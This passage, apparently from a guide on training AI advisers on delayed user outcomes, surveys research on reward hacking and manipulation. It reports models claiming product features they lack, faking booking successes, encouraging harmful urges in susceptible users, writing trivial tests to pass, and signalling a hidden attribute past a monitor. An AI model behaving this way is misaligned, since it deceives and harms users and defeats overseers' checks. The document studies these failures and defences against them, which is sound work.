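It can also produce a spurious correlation. If one group happens to contain more cautious people, its members will check more and be more content, even if the style had no effect. Over many small experiments, these chance differences look like evidence that checking makes people more content. A simple remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves. The developer measures the effect on checking in one half and the effect on contentment in the other, so the same chance difference can't appear in both.

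### Training a model to raise the indicator

An indicator that works well for comparing two existing styles can still fail as a reward. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the index, and 1% of its responses at the start are in a third style, style C. In this style, the assistant won't discuss the job offer until the user types "done" to confirm that they have checked their contract and savings. Nine in ten users type it, many after only a quick glance, and some users become so worried that they turn down a good job.

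| | Say they have checked | Predicted to be content | Actually content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 30% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Style B | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| Style C | 90% | 58.5% | 45% |

How much harm this does depends on how hard the developer trains. Let styles A and B share the other 99% of responses equally. With the formula from the first section, in which a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is:

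| | Style C's share | Predicted contentment | Actual contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| β = 0.02 | 15% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| β = 0.01 | 64% | 56.9% | 48.9% |

Moderate training helps users, mainly because style B replaces style A. With stronger training, the prediction keeps rising but contentment falls below its starting level, so a developer who watched only the index would miss the decline.

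One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave a similar example. A team might find that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications would raise activity on day 7 without building the habit that used to link it to activity on day 60.

Using several indicators makes it harder for a model to raise them without improving the outcome. Athey and colleagues discuss an advertiser who treats clicks as a sign of future purchases. In data from informative adverts, clicks and purchases go together, but clickbait produces only clicks. Adding the time people spend on the website reduces the error in predicting purchases, because clickbait is less likely to hold their attention. For the career adviser, the developer could ask users how many months their savings would last, which is harder to answer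 after a glance than "Have you checked?" But a model trained hard enough on that indicator may learn to raise it too, so the developer still needs real week-8 reports on the new model.

### Learning from outcomes that are only partly in

Real reports can also arrive in parts. Spotify uses a method that keeps the long-run outcome as its target and updates its estimate as parts of that outcome arrive. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Their outcome was the number of days someone listened to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it.

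In machine learning, a bandit is a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it picks. The name comes from slot machines. Zhang and colleagues' program works as follows:

1. It learns from older podcasts, which have complete 60-day records, how listening in the first days relates to listening later.
2. It gives each new podcast a typical estimate with a wide margin of uncertainty.
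3. Every day it updates the estimate with whatever has come in, including records from people who discovered the podcast three days ago.
4. To make a recommendation, it draws a plausible value for each podcast from the current estimates and picks the highest.

The last step, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain podcasts a chance to prove themselves. The updating in step 3 rests on a simple idea:

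expected late result = usual late result + b × (early result − usual early result)

Here b measures how much of an early lead has tended to last. Suppose career-advice styles that were 10 points better than usual in week 2 ended up 4 points better in week 8. Then b is 0.4, and a new style that leads by 5 points in week 2 gets a forecast of 2 points. The full method does this for all 60 days at once and relies less on early results when they come from only a few people. Complete records replace the forecast as they arrive, so a podcast with misleadingly good early results doesn't keep its high estimate.

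Zhang and colleagues first ran simulations with listening records for 200 podcasts. A program that used only whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. One that waited for complete records did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The program that used partial records did almost as well as an imaginary one that received every outcome immediately. In another simulation, a new podcast replaced the oldest of 60 every day. Waiting never helped there, because each podcast was replaced before its complete results arrived. The career adviser has the same problem when the company keeps replacing its models. But the method depends heavily on step 1. When the researchers removed what the program had learned from older podcasts, it did no better than the program that waited.

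Spotify then ran a two-month test in its app, comparing two versions of the system that ranked podcasts on a shelf of suggestions. The control version learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and the new one also used partial records. For recently released podcasts, the new version led to nearly 30% more discoveries per recommendation shown, and more than 50% more days of listening over the following 60 days. Across the whole shelf, days of listening rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly.

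These are large gains for such a test. But the control version had no information about how well new podcasts held their listeners, so it gave them all the same default value and was easy to beat on new podcasts. The tested version also left out Thompson sampling and always ranked podcasts by its best estimate, so the result supports using partial records but not any particular way of exploring.

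Career advice is a harder case because most of the adviser's users ignore the follow-up, while Spotify records everyone's listening automatically. First-week listening can also hardly mislead for long, since those days count toward the 60-day total, whereas contentment in week 2 isn't part of contentment after six months. In the earlier example, style A was behind in weeks 2 and 8 but ahead after six months. A program could learn such a pattern, but only from past styles that the company had followed for the full six months.

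### Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

If early signs are missing or misleading, a developer can use a language model to simulate what happens next. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) proposes a method in which a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a second model simulates the consequences, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that.

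The theory behind it compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Utility here means the total benefit to the user from then on, with later benefits discounted:

- **Foresight value** is the average utility over the situations the user believes they may be in after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is the average utility over the situations the simulator considers possible.

In both cases, the user acts on what they believe. The difference is in who predicts the consequences.

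Suppose the AI career adviser tells a user that the new firm is thriving, although it has no information about this. The user was going to take the job anyway, but now puts the chance of being content there at 85% instead of 60%, and so rates the advice more highly. A simulator given only the user's circumstances and decision would put the chance at, say, 50% with or without the claim, so the claim doesn't increase the adviser's reward. If the claim instead persuaded the user to leave an old job where the chance of being content was 62%, it would lower the simulated result by 12 percentage points.

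This works only if the simulator has no access to the assistant's claims. If its prompt includes the transcript, it may also treat the firm as thriving and generate eight good weeks, and the false claim would be rewarded again. The researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

They argue that the simulation can then be inaccurate without giving the assistant a reason to distort the facts. This is true as long as the user's decision stays the same. But if the simulator overrates small firms, the assistant gains by getting more people to join them, which it can do by exaggerating.

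The paper also proves that it helps to look further ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the later ones they miss can change the comparison between two responses by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if the evaluator sees only the present, 3.1 if it also sees the next ten steps, and 0.05 if it sees the next fifty. The proof covers only the error from stopping too early, so simulating the wrong future could add further error.

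### Televisions, restaurants and online courses

The researchers tested the method with chatbots that advise people on products in an online shop, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see which features an option had, which it lacked and which the description didn't specify, but the user couldn't. Each user had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and some also wanted the lowest price.

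The score for true utility depended on what the user bought:

- nothing: 0
- an option that fails the requirement: −1
- an option that meets it: the lowest price of any suitable option ÷ the price the user paid

In one conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution, priced at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77 (1,438 ÷ 1,860).

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as the user, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each of the three settings. "Partial hindsight" gave the judge only whether the purchase met the requirement, while "oracle hindsight" gave it the full facts.

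They trained the chatbots in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the recipe from the first section. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and adjusts the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
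|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Users were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO. Training with simulated outcomes made utility positive in every case, even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

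Training with simulated outcomes also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

Partial hindsight can miss the harm done when an adviser leaves out a better option, which is a problem for life advice. In one conversation, two dishwashers met the user's requirement, one at $770 and one at $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the user bought it. Because the purchase met the requirement, the judge had no reason to object. The same problem arises when someone takes a job offer and never learns of a better option that the adviser failed to mention.

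### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers also recruited 200 people in the United States for a shopping task. Each participant asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret. Half the participants talked to Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half to the same model trained with DPO using partial hindsight.

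| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

At first, participants liked the two chatbots about equally. Their ratings differed only once they knew what they had bought, and the differences in the last three rows are far too large to be due to chance. People's first ratings were related to how well they had chosen for the model trained with simulated outcomes, but not significantly for the other model. A developer couldn't have used first ratings alone to tell that other model's good conversations from its bad ones.

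This is strong evidence that ratings given too early can hide bad advice, and that simulating the outcome can fix the problem when that is easy to do. But the participants spent only about five minutes on the task and didn't have to use a television afterwards. The study also had only ten shopping tasks, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance.

### From product facts to a person's life

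The shop simulator only had to look up a feature in a table, but a simulator for the career adviser would have to predict what the user decides, what happens at the new firm, and how the user feels about it in week 8.

The researchers checked their simulated users against real ones. In each of ten shopping tasks, 30 people talked to the chatbots of two shops and said which they preferred. Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority preference in all ten tasks, and its decisions to buy or leave matched people's decisions 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. A majority vote also removes the differences between people, and career decisions depend on those differences, since one user may happily accept a risk that would worry another. The paper suggests adding individual preferences to the simulation in future.

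Feelings are probably harder to simulate than purchases. Meyvis and colleagues found that people predict their own feelings badly. A language model trained on people's writing may repeat their mistakes, and it would then reward advice that it wrongly predicts will make people happy.

As with users' own forecasts, an error that is the same for everyone does no damage. The dangerous errors are those that favour one decision over another. In the earlier example, 60% of style A's users leave their old job and 30% of style B's do. If the simulator overrates the contentment of people who leave by e points, style A gains 0.6e and style B gains 0.3e:

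simulated lead of style B = 6 − 0.3e

At e = 10 the lead falls to 3 points, and at e = 20 it disappears. With a larger error, training would favour reassurance again.

Keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulation is also harder than in the shop, where the facts came from a product table. The career adviser learns about the job from the user, who may repeat the adviser's claim that the firm is thriving as a fact. Style B also leads users to mention details about savings and contracts that style A's users never mention, so the simulator would have more information about one group than the other. The developer could give the simulator only what users wrote before the first response and their answers to a few standard questions that everyone gets in week 0.

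A simulation has two advantages over real follow-ups. The developer can run both styles on the same user, and can simulate a hundred futures instead of one, so that a single lost client doesn't decide the rating. Averaging over these futures reduces the effect of luck within the simulation, but it doesn't correct any errors in the model's predictions about how people fare after they change jobs.

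The developer can look for such errors by comparing simulated reports with real ones that were not used to build the simulator. About 100 replies each from people who left and people who stayed give a good chance of detecting that the simulator overrates leaving by 20 points. Detecting an error of 10 points takes about 390 replies from each group. Both numbers are well below the 1,080 per style needed to measure the effect of the advice directly, provided the people who reply are typical of the rest.

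Even a simulator that passes may fail on a new assistant, because passing shows only that it can predict how people fare when they leave a job after talking to the current one. A new assistant may persuade different people to leave, such as those with little savings who would previously have stayed, and the old reports contain few people like them. A randomised trial with real follow-ups would reveal such a failure in either a simulator or an index based on early indicators.

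## How training on outcomes can reward manipulation, and what limits it

When a developer trains on the week-8 reports, anything that makes those reports more favorable raises the model's score, even if it doesn't help the user. Manipulation here means influence on a user's beliefs, wishes, actions or reports that raises the model's score without serving the user. The model doesn't have to intend it. If a few responses happen to manipulate users in this way, they score well, and training makes similar responses more common.

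### Four ways to raise the score

A response can raise an immediate rating only by influencing what the user thinks at the end of the conversation. By week 8, the user has also made a decision, got used to the results and chosen whether to answer the follow-up, all of which the assistant can affect.

An assistant trained on outcomes can steer people towards choices that are easy to be content with. In the earlier example, 62% of the users who stayed in their old job were content in week 8, compared with 42% of those who left. An assistant that talked everyone into staying would score 62%, more than style B's 56%. But after six months, 70% of the leavers were content and still 62% of the stayers, so this assistant would have talked some people out of a better job.

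An assistant can get better reports from users by lowering their standards. Someone who hoped for interesting work may settle for dull work if the assistant tells them that hardly anyone enjoys their job. Their week-8 report then improves even though the job is no better. Lowering someone's standards is sometimes good advice, because some hopes are unrealistic, but the reports look the same whether or not the advice was good.

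The assistant can also affect who reports. In the earlier calculation, 10% of the discontented users replied, and 75% of all replies were favourable. If the assistant makes people feel that a bad result is their own fault, some may be too embarrassed to answer. Suppose the reply rate of discontented users falls to 5%. Unfavourable replies then drop from 50 to 25 while favourable replies stay at 150, so the favourable share rises to 86% although no user is better off.

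Finally, it can make people dependent. Suppose the developer adds up each user's ratings over eight weeks. A style B user who settles the matter in one conversation contributes 0.7 on average, while a style A user who comes back every week for more reassurance contributes 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The styles differ by only 0.1 per conversation, so nearly all of the gain comes from the user still having doubts and coming back.

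Designers use the term "dark patterns" for features that work against the user. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dark patterns of chatbots into categories, including language that steers people towards particular choices and patterns that prolong use.

The horizon is the period whose rewards count in training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why a longer horizon can make influencing users more rewarding. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a model can't learn them if the horizon is only one step. Others lower the score at first. If persuading a user to expect less takes 10 points off the score in the first week and adds 2 points in every later week, the total effect becomes positive in week 7, so an eight-week horizon would reward it but a four-week horizon would not.

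But a longer horizon can also expose harm, such as readers losing trust in a website that uses clickbait. A developer can't easily get this benefit without the added risk of rewarding manipulation.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for a given event stays the same. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, each step has a state of the world, s, and a state of the user's mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action, a, can change both, and the reward R depends on the user's mind at the time. A developer who adds up people's reactions as they happen is then maximising

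R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

In one example, an assistant can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, so showing it scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, so showing him each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and at any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

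Bob would never want this given his current preferences, but he would always want it after being converted. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and we can't determine from the mathematics which set to use. The same numbers could also apply to an assistant that introduces Bob to a difficult kind of music, which could be a good education.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose standards should count, and find a flaw in each:

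| Standards that count | For the career adviser | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Add up contentment week by week | Rewards changing people early to please them later |
| The user's at the end | Ask in week 8 | Ignores what the user wanted before |
| The user's at the start | Score the result by the week-0 goal | Holds people to goals they may outgrow |
| Those the user would have developed without the assistant | Estimate them from people who got no advice | Rules out helping people to develop better standards |
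| The user's at each moment, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | Allow only advice that doesn't affect standards | May allow only doing nothing |
| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Use the immediate rating | Still rewards flattery and clickbait |
| One set that someone has declared correct | Let experts define a good job | Someone has to choose it |
| All that the user could come to have | Give only advice that every one of them prefers to no advice | May allow only doing nothing |

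Asking the user in week 8 means scoring the assistant by the standards the user holds then, which the assistant may have changed. In the researchers' example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant learns from her later satisfaction, it does best by soothing her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

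Scoring by the user's week-0 goal has the opposite problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that scores by his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one even though he hates it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a simple solution, but point out that people manage to help one another without a theory of changing preferences. The career adviser's developer could score each result twice, once by the week-0 goal and once by the user's view in week 8. Advice that scores well both times, such as reading a contract before signing it, is fairly safe to reinforce. If only the week-8 score improves, someone should read the conversations.

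### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' feedback produces manipulation. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

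| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful urge and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To report a success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | Wavers over something harmful, decides, and rates the later conversation | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
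| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The model had mostly behaved well before this training, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The third setting is closest to the career adviser because users act on the advice before they rate it. Users who went ahead with the harmful choice had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings, so the model scored better when more users made that choice. Delaying the ratings until people had acted therefore didn't prevent the harm. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because they had arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly. Still, someone's first weeks of smoking may well be pleasant, and an early follow-up would cover only those weeks.

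In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users hard to sway, leaving as few as 2% who still rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could read a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while treating the others appropriately. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention that these users were gullible.

Averages can easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users were susceptible, a follow-up with 1,080 replies would include about 22 of them, and they might all say they were content. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the trained models no worse than the original, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible.

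One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, at up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this reduced the harm only slightly, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the trained model from reporting false successes, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

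The experiment is good evidence that training will find users who reward harmful advice, if any exist. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions. Some probably exist, since Sharma and colleagues found that real users who had apparently acted on a false belief still rated their conversations above average. The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The evidence on long horizons is weaker. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the models behaved no worse than in runs of one or two steps.

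Training on real users' reactions has produced a milder example. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions people gave its chatbot, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which is harmless and presumably happened because people like to send a heart when a conversation ends warmly. But Meta justified using hearts on the grounds that they correlate with people coming back, and a model can also bring people back by making them dependent on it.

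### The case for learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI should nonetheless learn mainly from the consequences of its actions. An expert who judges advice before anyone follows it can't reward a strategy whose value they don't see, so the expert's understanding limits how good the model can become. Silver and Sutton would reward a health assistant for changes in resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor for exam results.

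They suggest two levels of learning. The user names a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network chooses and combines measurements that fit the goal. The assistant learns to improve results on those measurements. The network is adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so it can drop a measurement that turns out to be misleading.

Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals by themselves. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could also correct a bad reward gradually. In the well-known thought experiment where an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, for example, the reward could be changed in response to signs of human concern long before that happened. They add that experiments in the physical world take time,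 which may slow an AI's efforts to improve itself.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, disagrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. He argues that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the AI could pressure people into giving positive feedback or change them so that they give it. In his view, the two-level scheme only chooses among rewards that an AI can game. Correcting the reward by trial and error works today, but a sufficiently good planner would foresee the correction and hide its behaviour.

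A career adviser that can only write text won't bribe people, and Byrnes doesn't apply his harshest claims to today's language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human writing. But the results of Williams and colleagues support a milder version of his argument. Silver and Sutton rely on users to show distress when something goes wrong, but the susceptible users in that experiment gave positive ratings to the advice that harmed them.

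Slow feedback also makes a reward harder to correct. If the career adviser's reward is bad, the developer finds out after eight weeks at the earliest, and needs another eight to see whether the correction worked.

### Judging the reasoning instead

In an essay for the research organisation Ought (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that developers should supervise an AI's process rather than its outcomes. They would break a long task into steps that people can understand and judge each step on its merits. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched a telescope like it before.

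In one of their examples, an adviser on business decisions that is trained on outcomes learns to make whatever decisions brought good returns, while one whose process is supervised learns to make decisions that look good in advance to a person who has AI tools for examining them. A supervisor of the career adviser could check whether it asks about the right things, gets the figures right and draws sensible conclusions. The supervisor doesn't have to wait eight weeks, and the model gains nothing by discouraging unhappy users from replying.

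Stuhlmüller and Byun see two advantages in supervising process. It works for questions whose outcomes take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of a policy, and it leaves no outcome measure to game. But they admit that training a whole system on a final measure will almost always give better results on that measure. Such systems have replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and developers of advisers will be tempted to train on outcomes for the same reason.

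Supervisors also have to trust the reasoning they see. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write down its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It may therefore be hard to add process supervision to a model after training it on user feedback.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its return, which includes later rewards. MONA scores it by only two terms, both of which the developer calculates at the time of the action:

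immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Later effects therefore influence training only through this estimate. An action that sets up a later reward gets no credit for it unless the overseer can see in advance why the action is useful.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through several undesirable steps, none of which would have been enough alone. For example, if the career adviser's reward depends on whether users reach the goals it records in week 0, it could learn to suggest easy ones, such as still having a job in two months, and be rewarded in week 8 when users meet them.

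In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It received one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so it scored highly even when its programs were bad. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests no longer applied to the step of writing them. The model scored lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

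In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't notice. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. Changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its performance.

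The third experiment tested longer horizons in a simple grid world. A program was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. The program could score twice by pushing a block in front of the camera. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA version did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA version had to plan a bit further ahead to complete the task, but could still do so without cheating. This is clearer evidence that long horizons encourage cheating than the ten-step runs provided, though it comes from a toy world.

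### What the method costs and where it fails

MONA can't prevent a model from gaming its reward with a single response. If the overseer likes reassurance, reassuring responses still get a higher reward. This is a serious problem for the career adviser, so the overseer should be harder to flatter than the user.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. If the career adviser's overseers see no difference between the styles, it keeps using each half the time, and 53% of its users are content, compared with 56% if it had switched to style B. If the overseers prefer reassurance, that share can fall to 50%.

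Letting overseers see results to make their judgement more accurate can bring manipulation back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A fixed model made the decision from the rewritten text, and they used that decision's score as the approval. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality again, because the fixed model responded to the tone of the text.

In the *RLHS* experiments, simulated outcomes reduced false claims about products, which are a single-step problem. Farquhar and colleagues fear that feedback from hindsight simulation will bring back multi-step problems in more capable models. They would keep approval independent of results and use other methods against bad single responses. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid-world experiment, examines the same trade-off. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA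 turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers of today's systems to improve their monitoring first rather than use MONA, and to keep MONA for models whose tricks people can no longer detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges that MONA reduces performance and that a powerful agent could still exploit the approval. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting because he thinks very capable AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this.

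For an adviser that answers a single question, MONA would rule out training on the week-8 reports, so a developer who wants to learn from them needs a compromise.

### Using outcomes for tests or for training judges

The most cautious compromise is to use outcomes only to test finished models. If a developer tests 20 versions for eight weeks and keeps the best, that choice carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the outcomes. Training on 10,000 yes-or-no replies can give a model up to 10,000 bits, so it could learn far more about how particular kinds of users react.

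But a manipulative version can still win the test, and the effect adds up over repeated rounds of selection, so the developer has to look for manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the UK, the US and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The career adviser's developer would need both measures, because a manipulative tactic can fail, and a user can change their mind for good reasons.

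Outcomes can also help train the judges. Career experts could study old conversations with their results, then judge new responses without seeing what they led to. They might learn that people with three weeks of savings rarely do well after resigning. If they notice that vague answers tend to come before good reports, they can ask why before rewarding vagueness. Outside judges are also harder to target than users, since the model usually has no information about them.

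A reward model that predicts week-8 reports offers less protection, because it will reward lower standards if they lead to better reports. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with using a prediction market to approve the rewritten loan applications. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, so the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it.

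Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest using such a predictor only to choose between options that look about equally good to a human supervisor. This limits the damage to responses the supervisor would have accepted anyway. But if supervisors accept both reassurance and questions about savings, the choice depends on the predictor's output, and the assistant may still learn whichever style produces better reports.

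### Removing the reward for changing people

Some measures, such as salary, are harder for the assistant to influence than contentment, because lowering a user's standards doesn't change the figure on their payslip. If the developer can get salary figures for everyone, the results also don't depend on who answers the follow-up. But the assistant still influences the user's decision. It can steer people towards well-paid jobs they will hate if the reward is salary, or towards safe jobs if the reward is staying in a job.

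Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to reward better results without rewarding changes in the person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example, and a career user's standards would be another. Their objective gives each action the score it would get if the delicate part had developed as it does under some default action:

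score of advice a = result of a, judged by the standards the user would have had after the default advice

Suppose the default is style A, and a new style D tells people to expect less from work. Its effects on contentment, in percentage points compared with style A, might be:

| | Through decisions | Through standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style B | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Style D | −2 | +10 | +8 |

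Training on contentment favours style D. A path-specific objective counts only the first column, so it favours style B.

A randomised trial measures only the total effect, because nobody can observe a user who made their decision after style D but has the standards they would have had after style A. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the separate effects that make up this total. The developer therefore has to assume a causal model of how advice changes standards, and if the model is wrong, the objective may still reward manipulation.

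A rough substitute is to ask in week 8 only for facts, such as pay and working hours, and to score them by how much the user cared about each in week 0. This brings back Derek's problem, because people sometimes have good reasons to change what they want.

Even a perfect path-specific objective only removes the reward for changing people's standards, so the assistant can still change them by accident. The approach is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. The researchers call this condition stability and describe proving it as an open problem.

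### Keeping the adviser out of the follow-up

A developer can also prevent the adviser from directly influencing the follow-up. A separate system can send everyone the same question on a fixed date, so that the adviser doesn't word it or choose who gets it. The user can write down their goal before the adviser's first response, so that the adviser can't suggest an easy one.

The original conversation can still discourage people from replying. Counting every missing reply as a bad outcome would remove the assistant's gain from this. If 150 of 1,000 users reply favourably, the score is 15% whether 50 or 25 dissatisfied users write back. But the assistant could then gain by getting more satisfied users to reply. If their reply rate rises from 30% to 40%, the score rises to 20%, and again nobody is better off. Paying a random sample of the silent users to answer, as described earlier, works better.

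Dependence needs a separate measure, because someone who now asks the assistant about every decision may be perfectly content in week 8. Excluding return visits from the reward only removes the assistant's direct gain from bringing people back. The developer could ask whether users feel able to make their next career decision without the assistant, and use the answers only for testing, so that the assistant doesn't learn to give people false confidence.

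## Protecting privacy when outcomes are tracked

Someone who reads a log of the career adviser's conversations can learn that a user thought about leaving their job in March. Once the developer attaches the week-8 report, the reader also learns that the user resigned and regrets it. The developer must keep an email address or account linked to a sensitive question for eight weeks to send the follow-up, and then add what the user did to the same record. An employer or an ex-partner's lawyer could do more harm with that record than with the question alone, since many people who ask about resigning or divorce never go through with it.

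The record often covers other people too. Someone explaining why a new job went badly may mention a partner's depression or a child's trouble at school. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship. If a user later reports leaving a partner described this way, the developer has a record of the accusation and of an outcome that seems to confirm it. The partner never agreed to be included in this record and cannot correct it.

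Data terms for large assistants differed widely in 2025, and companies revise them often. Anthropic kept consumer chats with Claude for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user had switched this off, and removed deleted chats within 30 days, with some exceptions. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. A developer that fully deletes a conversation after 30 days cannot link it to an outcome reported in week 8.

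OpenAI's terms let it train on a whole conversation when the user has rated a response in it, even if that user has opted out of training. If a developer treated replies to follow-ups the same way, a user who had asked for advice about their boss and tapped "content" when later asked about the outcome would let the developer train on the whole conversation.

### What the law requires

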